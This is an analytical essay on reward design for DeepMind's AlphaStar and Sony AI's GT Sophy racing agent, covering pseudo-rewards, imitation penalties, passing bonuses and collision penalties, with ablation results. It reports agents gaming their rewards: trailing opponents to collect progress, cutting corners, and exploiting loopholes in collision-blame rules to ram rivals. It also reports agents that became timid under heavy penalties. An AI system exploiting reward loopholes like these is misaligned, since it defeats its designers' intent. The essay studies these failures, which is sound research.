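Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25 per cent and was zero otherwise. If the build-order and cumulative-statistics rewards were activated independently, the agent was rewarded only for the result in about 56 per cent of games, with one pseudo-reward added in about 38 per cent and both in about 6 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the choice of 25 per cent. One benefit is that an agent given an unsuitable z often had no reward for following it.

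AlphaStar also had a separate value function for each reward. One predicted whether the agent would win, and the others predicted the pseudo-reward it would earn for each kind of resemblance to human play. OpenAI Five added all its rewards together before learning from them, so changes in gold and health could obscure a small gain in wins. With separate predictions, an unexpected build order doesn't obscure the prediction of the result. Winning and resembling human play can still conflict, because all the rewards adjust the same policy.

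The training program minimised a single quantity, called the loss, which was a weighted sum of the terms for the win-or-loss reward, the terms for each pseudo-reward, a penalty for departing from human play and a bonus for varied actions. The weights are not in the paper itself but in the pseudocode published alongside it.

The weights determine when an agent should abandon the human plan. The rewards for a win and a loss differ by 2, so raising the chance of winning by one percentage point, at the expense of losing, adds 0.02 to the expected reward for the result. If, for illustration, each change to the build order reduced the reward by 0.05, the agent would gain from any single change that improved its chance of winning by more than 2.5 points, and it would treat z as a suggestion. If the penalty were 0.5, a change would have to add more than 25 points, which few single changes to an opening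 could do, so the agent would follow z almost regardless of the opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues mention the pseudo-rewards only for the main agents, but they also write that the three types of agent differ only in their opponents and in how they are saved and reset. That would mean the exploiters received the pseudo-rewards too.

### Imitation and the penalty for leaving it

AlphaStar's training also used human games in two ways that are not rewards. In the first, DeepMind trained a network for each faction to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, and then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This further training raised the win rate against the "elite" built-in opponent from 87 to 96 per cent in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. The networks rated above 84 per cent of human players before any reinforcement learning. Every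 agent in the league started as a copy of one of them.

The second was a penalty for drifting away from the imitating network. In any situation, both the network and the agent assigned a probability to each possible action. The penalty increased with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of how much they differ that is zero when they match.

The penalty applies to each decision as the agent makes it, whatever the decision leads to. It discourages an agent from no longer building aircraft, which people sometimes build, because the imitating network still gives some probability to the actions that lead to them. A pseudo-reward depends on what the agent has built, and the value function passes credit for it back to earlier decisions. It can lead the agent to carry one strategy through to the end, including steps to which the imitating network gives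 low probability.

### Ratings with and without human data

DeepMind tested these uses of human data in small runs with one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. The runs included only main agents and stopped at ten billion steps. Vinyals and colleagues computed each agent's Elo rating from the results of 11,000 games against a fixed set of opponents. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

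| Agent | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same with the penalty for leaving imitation | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same with z added | 1,540 | 140 |

In the same tests, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent had a rating of 418 and the elite one 603. An agent that learned from wins and losses without any human data was therefore well below the easiest opponent, even though it practised against a league of agents at its own level. DeepMind's 2017 agents might have failed because they played only a fixed opponent that always beat them. The newer result shows that better-matched opponents were not enough, at least within ten billion steps.

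The third row is surprising because reinforcement learning improved the imitating network by only 84 points when nothing held the agent to human play, compared with 464 points with the penalty in place. A plausible reason is that the unrestrained agent gave up strategies it could not yet play well and then had no way to relearn them, as in the aircraft example.

Adding z brought another 140 points. By the two formulas in the paper's methods, that advantage means winning between 59 and 64 per cent of games, which is useful but much less than the effect of the penalty. We can learn little about the pseudo-rewards themselves from this comparison, because adding z both gave the network a description of a strategy as an input and rewarded the agent for following it. DeepMind reported no run with the input alone. It also added the components in only one order, so z might have contributed more without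 the penalty, or the penalty less with z already present.

The choice of opponents also affects the ratings. The test set held 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with cannons or early flying units, and 40 agents from the first part of the full league. All of them had learned from human games, so the test favours agents that have practised against human strategies. That is reasonable if the aim is to beat people, but it would underrate an agent with a strong and unfamiliar style. This bias can hardly account for a rating of 149.

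The exploiters in the league raised the main agents' rating by at least about as much as z did. In the same kind of test, main exploiters raised it from 1,540 to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

### What stayed on, and what z was in matches

Vinyals and colleagues describe no annealing of the pseudo-rewards or of the penalty for diverging from the imitating network. They write that training minimised this divergence "continually", and that human data kept varied styles of play in use throughout. AlphaStar also had no discount that could change during training, as OpenAI Five's did. Its reward therefore had no final phase in which only the result counted. In games where no pseudo-reward was active, the reward was win or loss alone throughout the league, although the penalty still applied.

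In its official games, AlphaStar used what DeepMind calls the unconditional policy, which leaves the agent free to choose its own strategy. The network learned to play this way during imitation learning, when z was set to zero in a tenth of cases, and during the part of reinforcement learning in which it received no z.

The agents played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's online service. After 44 days of league training, the final version was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings put it in Grandmaster, the top league, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The imitating networks had averaged 3,699. These ratings use Battle.net's scale and are not comparable with those in the table. Each of the final version's ratings was an earlier estimate updated with only 30 games, and opponents did not know whom they were facing. The test therefore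 did not measure how well a player could do after studying AlphaStar over many games, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

DeepMind also used z in testing. The 17 agents with human strategies each had one z, chosen by hand and fixed throughout training. The league never trained against these agents, but the main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on. This suggests that the main agents were becoming more robust to strategies from outside the league, and not only to one another.

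### When others followed the recipe

DeepMind acknowledged that its method works only where a large number of human demonstrations exists, and that choosing what to put in z took knowledge of the game. Choi contrasts AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, which used "hand-crafted intermediate rewards" and scripted actions. The contrast is fair for the scripts, but the rewards differ only in degree, because someone at DeepMind decided to compare the first 20 constructions but not the number of units.

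The Chinese company Tencent tested how well AlphaStar's method transferred to another agent, TStarBot-X. The developers had far less computing power than DeepMind, which had trained 12 agents on 32 specialised processors each for 44 days. They limited the agent to games between two Zerg players and began with imitation of 309,571 human games. The imitating agent beat the elite built-in opponent in 90 per cent of games, whether z was zero or came from a set of 174 human examples, so z added nothing measurable to strength at that stage. The sampling of human games mattered more, as the win rate fell to 68 per cent without a weighting that favoured some games over others.

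The team then copied AlphaStar's league and found little strategic diversity in it, so they invented new types of league agent and used hand-written rules to guide the agent's choices.

This finding weakens any claim that z and a league of exploiters produce diversity by themselves. But it does not show that they failed in AlphaStar, because they may need large-scale training to work. An exploiter has to become good at an unusual strategy before it can beat opponents that are unprepared for it, and with little computation it may never become good enough. The finding also covers only Zerg against Zerg, whereas AlphaStar's final league had all nine combinations of factions.

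### Whether human data made AlphaStar or confined it

Strong evidence supports the argument that human data made the result possible. Imitation alone produced an agent better than most human players, and without human data the agent performed worse than the easiest built-in opponent. The mechanism is also plausible, because a strategy with many dependent steps gives no reward until all of them are in place, and recordings of human games show the steps together.

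The evidence is weaker for the claim that human data was necessary. In the full run, each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, with each piece of data used twice. That is about 190 billion steps, roughly ten to twenty times the length of the small runs. Nobody knows how well the agent rated 149 would have played after that much training. It was also rewarded only for winning, without shaped rewards like OpenAI Five's, so the tests don't cover learning from scratch with rewards for economy and combat.

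The opposing argument is that human data kept AlphaStar close to what people already do. Each agent began by imitating people, the penalty pulled it back toward imitation at every step, and in some games it earned reward for building what a person had built. This seems to have had an effect. AlphaStar could target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can, but it did not seem to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data. The main agents also changed the mix of units they built much more slowly than the exploiters did.

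DeepMind wanted some of this confinement. It planned to test the agent against people, and winning through inhuman control would have been little evidence of strategic skill. Training against human-like play also helped prepare the agent for those matches. The main agents may have changed slowly because they found sound armies early, while the exploiters' task was to try odd ones.

Human data also did not prevent all novelty. After his December 2018 matches against the early version, TLO said the agent had "demonstrated strategies I hadn't thought of before". Another example is the habit of building extra workers, which appeared in that version even though its agents also started from imitation. In the October version, z covered only the opening and the list of things built, so the agent chose when and how to fight. AlphaStar's final ratings were about 2,350 points above those of the networks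 it had started from, so it played human strategies far better than the people it had mostly copied.

These observations fit an agent that improved on human strategies without moving far from them. They don't establish whether it would have found better strategies if DeepMind had constrained it less. Lowering the penalty to zero late in the run, once the agent could play many strategies well, would have tested this directly, but Vinyals and colleagues reported no such run.

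## Gran Turismo Sophy: rewards for speed and for passing, 2020 to 2021

Sony AI began work on GT Sophy in 2020 and trained it from scratch, whereas AlphaStar started from human games. Its reward was a sum of hand-written terms, like OpenAI Five's, but no term rewarded winning. Three terms penalised collisions with other cars, and the other five trained the agent to drive fast, stay on the track and pass.

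### Progress in place of lap time

In a time trial, a car drives alone and tries to set the fastest lap. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the agent at each step for the distance the car advanced along the track's centre line. A reward based on lap time would reach the agent only once a lap, after hundreds of decisions. A car that covers more distance in a given time also laps faster, so maximising the distance reward is nearly the same as minimising lap time if the discount factor is high enough.

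Discounting still favours short-term rewards. Braking for a corner reduces progress immediately and increases it only later, so agents that Fuchs and colleagues trained on progress alone did not brake for sharp corners and ground along the walls. A fixed penalty for touching a wall did not solve the problem, because the agent ignored a small penalty and responded to a large one by braking to a halt and staying there.

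The wall penalty that worked was proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy. Touching a wall at 50 km/h incurs a quarter of the penalty for touching it at 100 km/h, so the agent can risk driving close to a wall but still has reason to avoid hitting it. With these two terms, the agent beat the fastest human lap in all three combinations of car and track tested, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds. Each human record was the best among 28,000 to 52,000 players.

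### The five terms

GT Sophy kept both ideas and added three more terms. Wurman and colleagues trained it for three tracks: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the cars exceed 300 km/h. The agent acted ten times a second, and after each step it received a weighted sum of the terms below. A prime (′) marks a value after the step.

| Term | Reward for one step, before weighting | What it discourages |
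|---|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l, or 0 while off course | Driving slowly |
| Off-course penalty, Seaside and Maggiore | −(o′ − o) × v′² | Cutting corners |
| Off-course penalty, Sarthe | −(o′ − o) × v′ | Cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | −(w′ − w) × v′² | Scraping along walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty, Seaside and Maggiore | −(sum over four tyres of slip ratio, up to 1, × slip angle) | Losing grip |
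| Passing bonus | Sum over nearby opponents of L − L′ | Following instead of passing |

Here l is the car's distance along the centre line in metres, o and w are the total times it has spent off course and against a wall, and v is its speed in km/h. L is the distance in metres to an opponent, which is negative if the opponent is behind.

Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand and list a separate set for each track in the paper's extended data. The weights must compensate for very large differences in the size of the raw terms. At 200 km/h, before weighting, one step of progress adds about 5.6 to the reward, while one step off course subtracts 4,000 under the squared formula (if time is in seconds). The squared speeds sometimes produced penalties so large that they destabilised training, and the team had to cap the size of the updates to the value function.

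The game counts a car as off course when at least three tyres are out of bounds. The agent earns no progress reward during that time, which removes much of the incentive to cut corners. Suppose a 100-metre corner takes two seconds to drive properly and one second with a shortcut. Over those two seconds, a car that stays on the track earns 100, while a car that takes the shortcut earns nothing for the first second and perhaps 50 for the next. An agent can still gain by briefly running wide to carry more speed onto a long straight, but the off-course penalty discourages this.

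The two versions of this penalty differ in how they depend on speed. Driving 100 metres off course takes 3.6 seconds at 100 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 200 km/h. The squared formula gives raw penalties of 36,000 and 72,000 respectively. The Sarthe formula gives 360 in both cases, so the penalty in effect depends only on the distance driven off course. The team chose the milder formula because the squared one gave extreme values at Sarthe's speeds. Corners there are also easy to cut, so the team doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes, which are tight S-bends.

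Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) reports that an agent with no off-course penalty in its reward cut corners at Sarthe and lapped faster, but the game would have given it a 28-second penalty for cutting them.

Sony AI considered the other time-trial terms sufficient in principle and added the tyre-slip term to speed up training. The slip ratio measures how much a tyre spins or locks relative to the road, and the slip angle is the difference between where the tyre points and where it is going. The formula multiplies the two, so it gives no penalty for wheelspin in a straight line and the largest penalty when a tyre both spins and slides sideways. The agent still slid when that was quicker. At Seaside, where the term applied, the car drifted through a series of left and right turns with little loss of speed.

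### Removing the terms for speed

Wurman and colleagues tested two of the time-trial terms at Maggiore, averaging five runs for each version of the reward. With every term in place, the agent lapped in 114.47 seconds and stayed within the track limits on 98 per cent of its laps. Without the off-course penalty, it lapped in 115.07 seconds and stayed within the limits on 90 per cent of its laps.

Surprisingly, the agent got slower at Maggiore when it was free to leave the track, though it got faster at Sarthe. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that leaving the track gains less time at Maggiore. The penalty would then help by steering the agent away from lines that are bad anyway, which makes the good ones easier to find.

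The second test replaced the progress reward with a fixed penalty for each step, the standard way to reward finishing quickly. The average lap time rose above 130 seconds. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee quotes a stronger claim from the paper's first draft, that this agent never learned to complete the track.

A fixed penalty per step matches the real goal better than a progress reward does, because its total over a lap is exactly the lap time. But the agent receives the same penalty on every step, whatever it does, until it crosses the line. The racing version of GT Sophy had a discount factor of 0.9896, which gives a horizon of 9.6 seconds. With that discount factor, finishing a 114-second lap one second earlier reduces the total discounted penalty, measured from the start of the lap, by less than 0.0001 out of about 96. The agent therefore gets almost no useful feedback until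 it is near the finish.

OpenAI met the same problem when it rewarded only winning in Dota 2, and it raised the discount factor to compensate. Wurman and colleagues report no run that combined a fixed penalty with a longer horizon, so their result shows that a fixed penalty fails with training settings suited to the progress reward, but it might work with others. They also report no tests of the wall and tyre-slip penalties.

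### Ten days of practice

The game runs only in real time, so the team trained a time-trial agent on ten PlayStations with 20 cars each. According to Sony AI, the agent could complete laps after an hour, though slowly, and matched the game's built-in drivers after about eight hours. Within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in the team's reference data, which covered more than 17,700 people for Maggiore.

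The last few tenths of a second took much longer. The agent trained for at least another nine days and had accumulated over 45,000 hours of driving, in time trials alone, before its lap times stopped improving. That total is consistent with the hardware, since 200 cars driving around the clock accumulate 4,800 hours a day. Wurman and colleagues repeated the Maggiore training with 15 different random starting points, and every run became faster than the best human. Most needed about ten days, and the slowest needed 25.

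On 2 July 2021, three leading players each had 30 minutes to beat GT Sophy's time on one track. They could see its car as a "ghost", an image they could drive through.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (s) | GT Sophy (s) | Margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

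The result at Maggiore was close. Without its off-course penalty, the agent was 0.6 seconds slower, nearly three times its margin over Gallo. In August, after studying the ghost, Gallo lapped in 114.181 seconds, faster than GT Sophy had lapped at the event. The agent's best time over 200 laps was still slightly faster, at 114.071 seconds, though its average was 114.208.

To check whether it had fitted its method too closely to three tracks, the team trained an agent in the same way for the Nürburgring Nordschleife, a 20.8-kilometre circuit with more than 150 corners. The agent lapped in 5:22.975, almost four seconds faster than Fraga's human record of 5:26.682. This is good evidence that a reward for progress plus a few penalties works for driving without opponents, though Sony AI did not report whether it had to change the reward weights.

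### Why progress did not teach passing

Wurman and colleagues found that in races, an agent trained with the same reward learned to stay behind an opponent that was fast enough, collecting large rewards without risking a serious collision.

A small calculation shows why this can be the best policy and not simply a failure to learn. Suppose both cars drive at 180 km/h, which is 5 metres a step. With a discount factor of 0.9896, following the opponent is worth

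5 / (1 − 0.9896) ≈ 481.

If the agent could drive 1 per cent faster on a clear road, passing successfully would earn it about 5 more. A crash that stopped the car for half a minute would lose nearly all of the 481. Passing therefore raises the expected reward only if the risk of such a crash is below about 1 per cent. A human racer accepts a larger risk because race position matters, but the progress reward does not count it.

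### The passing bonus

The team's remedy followed an earlier project in the same game, *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which added a continuous reward for overtaking to the reward for progress. The earlier project used the overtaking reward in a three-stage curriculum that introduced parts of the task in order, while GT Sophy practised every kind of situation throughout its training.

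The passing bonus rewards ground gained on each opponent who is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. An agent that closes from 30 metres to 28 earns 2 before weighting, and it loses 2 if it falls back to 30. This gives it feedback during a long approach, before it completes a pass. It also loses reward when an opponent catches up from behind, so it has a reason to defend its place.

If a metre gained on an opponent earns the same reward as a metre of progress, then moving from 10 metres behind to 10 metres ahead earns as much as 20 metres of progress, or about 17 if the pass takes three seconds and the agent discounts later rewards. In the example above, this extra reward raises the acceptable risk of a crash from about 1 per cent to roughly 5 per cent.

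### Could dropping back and passing again pay?

An agent rewarded for passing could fall back and pass again to collect the reward repeatedly, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent learned to undo a rewarded action and repeat it. Wurman and colleagues write that, to prevent this, they also penalized the agent for losing ground.

The table shows a test of this using GT Sophy's discount factor. Each pass or drop back moves the agent 20 metres relative to one opponent and is treated as instantaneous for simplicity, with five seconds between moves. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical bonus that rewards gains and ignores losses.

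| What the agent does | Actual bonus | Bonus for gains only |
|---|---|---|
| Passes once and stays ahead | 20 | 20 |
| Passes, drops back and stays behind | 8.1 | 20 |
| Passes and drops back over and over | 12.6 | 30.8 |
| Starts ahead and stays there | 0 | 0 |
| Starts ahead, drops back and passes again | −8.1 | 11.9 |

With the actual bonus, an agent does best to pass once and stay ahead, but if losses didn't count, it would do best to keep dropping back and passing again. Dropping back also delays its progress along the track, but if the two terms have equal weight, this lowers its reward by only 7.4 in this example, and repeated passing would still earn more than passing once.

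The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, with the agent's lead over the opponent as the potential. The potential stops changing once the opponent is out of range. However, the formula leaves out the discount factor. This adds an extra reward of 0.0104 per step for each metre of lead and subtracts the same amount for each metre behind. The omission is useful because an exactly potential-based bonus could only have helped the agent learn whichever policy was already best under the other terms, even if that was following a fast opponent.

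An agent can gain on its opponents by cutting a corner, so at Sarthe the team switched off the passing bonus in the first and last chicanes. If they also switched off the penalty for losing ground there, this left a gap in the protection against loops, because an agent could fall back 10 metres inside a chicane without penalty and earn a reward of 10 for making up the distance afterwards. The opponent would have to be slow enough to catch within a few seconds, and Wurman and colleagues report no such behavior.

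### What the bonus achieved, and its short view

To measure the effect of the passing bonus, the researchers trained agents without it and raced them in teams of four against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy. The eight cars score 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of finishing, so an even match gives each team 19.5. The full agent scored 19.73. The agent without the bonus scored 14.88, close to the 15 points a team would get for finishing third, fourth, sixth and eighth.

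This was the largest loss of the four changes compared. The other three removed parts of the agent's practice at using the slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance behind another car, and gave scores between 16.73 and 19.41. The opponents were about as fast as the agent, and in that situation a reward for progress alone encourages following. The bonus would probably matter less against slow cars.

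Some of GT Sophy's weaknesses are consistent with an immediate passing bonus and a horizon of under ten seconds. The agent takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even if that leaves the opponent enough room to use the slipstream and pass it back. If the opponent does so 15 seconds later, the agent loses the reward of 20 it gained, but at the moment of passing it discounts that loss to about 4. It also tries hard to pass opponents who are about to serve a penalty, when a patient driver would wait for them to slow down.

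J. Christian Gerdes, who works on automated race cars and refereed the paper, criticized the passing reward after the first event. In the July race at Seaside, three GT Sophy cars running close together fell back from the cars ahead. Gerdes suspected that they had mistimed attempts to pass one another, and he blamed the passing reward's short horizon. An experienced racer, he wrote, would follow the car in front to catch up with the pack.

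The team agreed that GT Sophy had little sense of strategy, but listed other faults in the July agent, including that it was timid around other cars and could not use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead. That gap is beyond the 40 metres at which the passing bonus starts, although the reward for progress should still have encouraged driving flat out. The team changed the practice situations to correct these faults, and the October agent consistently beat the July one. The team also changed the network, the opponents and some of the rewards, so the improvement is only weak evidence about the bonus itself.

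### No reward for the finishing position

None of GT Sophy's eight reward terms depends on finishing order, and none directly rewards gaining a place or completing a lap. The published code treats driving as an endless task and never marks a step as the last of a race. The inputs that Wurman and colleagues list do not include the number of laps left, so the agent could not tell when it was on the final lap and take more risks.

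A reward for finishing position would have made little difference, because the agent's horizon was 9.6 seconds and seven laps of Sarthe take more than 20 minutes. The reward would have influenced the agent only as it approached the finish line. The team used finishing positions later, to choose which of its thousands of saved agents to enter. The last candidates raced one another in a tournament that used the event's scoring system.

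GT Sophy's reward weights did not follow a schedule. Wurman and colleagues give one set for each track and describe no change to the weights or the discount factor during a run, whereas OpenAI Five's team spirit and horizon rose during training. The team made changes between runs, including small ones to some rewards after July. It told the referees that, of all the settings, it had studied the reward terms and the agent's inputs most thoroughly. Each experiment occupied 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days, which limited how many combinations the team could try, and it claimed only that the final values were good enough.

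## Gran Turismo Sophy: penalties for unsporting driving, 2021

The rewards for progress and passing encouraged GT Sophy to get ahead of other cars, which it could do by knocking them off the road. The team spent much of 2021 looking for penalties that would prevent this without making the agent give way to everyone.

### Contact without blame

In official races, stewards review each incident immediately, and the game slows a penalised car to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until it has served its penalty. Wurman and colleagues describe the rules as ambiguous. The stewards' decisions depend on context, such as how the contact affected the cars in the next few moments. A touch that is harmless on a straight can send a car off the track at the entry to a fast corner.

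The game flagged contact between two cars but did not indicate who was at fault or whether a steward would have acted. The team therefore needed a formula, computed ten times a second, to replace the judgment of a person watching a replay.

Human opponents made this harder. A person might brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and the agent following behind could hit the car and be penalized. A driver's mistake can therefore get an opponent punished, whereas a poor move in chess or Go only helps the opponent.

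### A penalty for every collision

The team began with the simplest rule, penalising the agent for any contact with another car, whoever caused it. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* had used the same kind of yes-or-no penalty, with a setting that balanced avoiding contact against overtaking boldly.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that these agents were sometimes overcautious when racing skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. They would brake near other cars or give way when one approached. A human opponent who noticed this could have gained places just by driving up to them.

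To show the effect of collision penalties clearly, the team trained an agent with very large ones. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

The short horizon helps to explain why waiting could be the best policy. With the October 2021 agent's discount factor, a car that keeps driving at 180 km/h can expect about 481 in future progress reward. Stopping for ten seconds would lose about 312 of that, ignoring the time needed to speed up again. If the expected collision penalty from driving in traffic were more than 312, the agent would do better to stop. Losing the race would not change this, because no reward term depended on the finishing order.

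### Rules for blame, and their loopholes

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. One idea was to train a classifier on labelled collisions to predict which car was to blame, but Sony AI did not have enough of them. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

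The team wrote rules by hand, using the few examples it had and conversations with stewards. It tried several versions, and each time the agent found a way to hit an opponent without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that when they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

A rule that judges almost every collision in a sample correctly can still lead to worse driving than a less accurate rule if it misjudges a rare kind of collision. If an agent can gain ground from that kind of collision without a penalty, training makes it common. For example, if a rule always blames the car behind, an agent in front can swerve across its opponent's path, keep its place and leave the opponent with the blame. This example is hypothetical because Sony AI did not publish the rules it tried, but aggressive blocking was one of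 the faults the testers saw.

Just over a week before the first public event on 2 July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony's best racers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked them when they tried to pass. The testers warned that this driving would get the agents thrown out of the event for poor sportsmanship.

### The three penalties

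Within the week, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. The new reward had a small penalty for any contact and further penalties for contact that was more likely to be the agent's fault. The table gives the three terms, which the training program multiplied by their weights and added together.

| Penalty | Reward for one step, before weighting | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | −1 if the agent touches any opponent, otherwise 0 | All three |
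| Rear-end | −(sum of ‖v − vᵢ‖² over the opponents it touches that are ahead of it) | All three |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if any contact counts as unsporting, otherwise 0 | Sarthe only |

Here v is the agent's velocity, vᵢ is the velocity of opponent i, and ‖v − vᵢ‖ is the size of their difference. On a straight, a collision counts as unsporting only if the agent rear-ended or sideswiped an opponent. In a curve, every collision counts unless an opponent hit the agent from behind.

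Suppose the agent is driving at 50 metres a second (180 km/h) on a straight at Sarthe. The car ahead brakes early and has slowed to 47 when the agent hits it. The any-collision penalty is −1, the rear-end penalty is −(50 − 47)² = −9, and the unsporting-collision penalty is −1. If the other car had slowed to 44, the rear-end penalty would have been −36. The next table compares this collision with others, with speeds in metres a second.

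| Contact at Sarthe | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hits the car ahead while going 3 m/s faster | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| Agent hits the car ahead while going 6 m/s faster | −1 | −36 | −1 |
| An opponent hits the agent from behind | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent swerves on a straight into a car slightly behind it | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| In a curve, a car slightly behind turns into the agent's side | −1 | 0 | −1 |

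These penalties still don't establish blame. The penalty in the first row is the same even if the driver ahead braked for no reason, and the one in the last row penalizes the agent for an opponent's mistake. The formulas cover situations in which stewards would often blame the agent, trading some fairness to it for simplicity.

According to Sony AI, the any-collision penalty stopped the agent from finding loopholes because it applied to every contact. The other two penalties let the team punish bad driving more heavily without a large penalty for every touch. Wurman and colleagues write that at Sarthe, where the cars are very fast and collisions especially hard to avoid, simply raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty there.

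The default weights of a later agent for Gran Turismo 7, the next game in the series, give a rough sense of how such penalties compare with the other rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the weights are 1 for progress, 0.5 for passing and −0.5 for the squared difference in speed in a collision. If distances are in metres and speeds in metres a second, gaining 20 metres on an opponent adds 10 to the reward, while bumping it at a difference of 1 metre a second subtracts 0.5. With those terms alone, an agent could increase its reward by pushing past another car at any difference below about 4.5 metres a second (16 km/h), as long as the contact lasted one step.

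A large enough fixed penalty closes that gap, because it adds the same amount to the penalty for a gentle push as for a hard crash. Later versions of GT Sophy kept this combination. The baseline in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has a penalty for any collision and "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault".

### The race of 2 July

Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers: Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu. The last of the three races, at Sarthe, counted for double points. GT Sophy won two of the races, but the human team won the event by 86 points to 70.

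The stewards gave the agents two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers one collision infraction. They did not disqualify the agents, so the one-week revision had worked in the sense that mattered most for the event.

The revision had also left the agent too cautious. In Nature's peer review file, the team reports that at Sarthe on 2 July the agent slowed down and moved over to let Yamanaka pass, whereas in late June the agents had pushed cars out of the way. Sony AI took the speed of this improvement as a sign of how thin the line is between winning at all costs and driving competitively but fairly. The July agent's timidity suggests that the revision had overcorrected.

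### What changed before the rematch

The team had 111 days before a rematch on 21 October with the same cars, tracks and drivers. Besides the changes already described to the practice situations, opponents, network and some of the rewards, it made small changes to the agent's inputs and worked on the July agent's poor starts. It also replaced the two specialised agents it had combined for July with a single agent that was good at both driving fast and racing in traffic.

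GT Sophy won the rematch by 104 points to 52.

| Race | Laps | GT Sophy's places | GT Sophy's points | Human team's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Maggiore | 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Sarthe (double points) | 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50 | 28 |

The agents won despite being penalized. At Sarthe, the race with the most incidents, they received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received several smaller penalties for leaving the track. GT Sophy had as many contact penalties in that one race as it had collision infractions in the whole July event. These counts are too small to show a trend, and an agent that no longer moves aside will be in more close fights. But they suggest that the October agent was faster and more assertive than the July one, and no cleaner in the stewards' judgment.

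The start at Sarthe remained difficult. All eight cars started from a standstill and soon reached a chicane together. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but there was always a lot of bumping when human drivers were in the race. The team tried many variations of the reward to find an agent that started in a way the test drivers accepted without losing too many places. In October the team used that agent for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

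Even so, the copy of GT Sophy that started in first place collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and dropped to last, but recovered to win. The teams raced again immediately afterwards with the starting agent driving the whole distance, and the results were similar, so the more competitive agent may have made little difference.

### Removing the penalties

To measure the effect of the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained agents with the October network and settings but without parts of the reward. One version lacked the any-collision penalty, and another had no collision penalties. Teams of four agents raced four copies of the October GT Sophy over seven laps of Sarthe. The researchers averaged two results over ten races: the team score, for which 19.5 is a tie, and the number of "questionable collisions", which they describe as a rough indication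 of possible penalties.

The agents became notably more aggressive as the team removed penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike. The scale on the chart of these results goes up to 120 questionable collisions, compared with 50 for a similar test of practice opponents, so removing the penalties probably did more damage than choosing poor opponents.

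The agent without the any-collision penalty is the more informative of the two because it still had penalties for rear-ending and unsporting contact. Those selective penalties were evidently not enough, which supports Sony AI's account of the loopholes. But the researchers reported no agent with only the any-collision penalty, so it is unclear how much the selective penalties contributed once the agent was skilled.

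The count of questionable collisions also deserves some caution, because it depends on a rule for which contacts are questionable, and the team had found gaps in every such rule. The count can still be useful if the agent isn't trained on that rule, since training then won't push it towards the gaps. The drivers' and stewards' judgments provide a check that doesn't depend on the rule.

### Choosing whom to practise against

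OpenAI Five played only copies of itself, including older ones. Wurman and colleagues found that practising only against copies did not prepare GT Sophy for human opponents, because copies brake where the agent expects them to. So they trained it against the game's built-in drivers, which are relatively slow, and agents from earlier experiments chosen for good behaviour.

Sony AI tested the choice of opponents by training five agents from scratch against each of three opponent groups. It raced these agents against the October GT Sophy at Sarthe, as in the test of the penalties, and used the last agent from each run instead of picking the best one by hand.

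| Practice opponents | Team score | Questionable collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in drivers only | Middling | Many |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Low | Not singled out as a problem |
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best of the three | Fewest overall |

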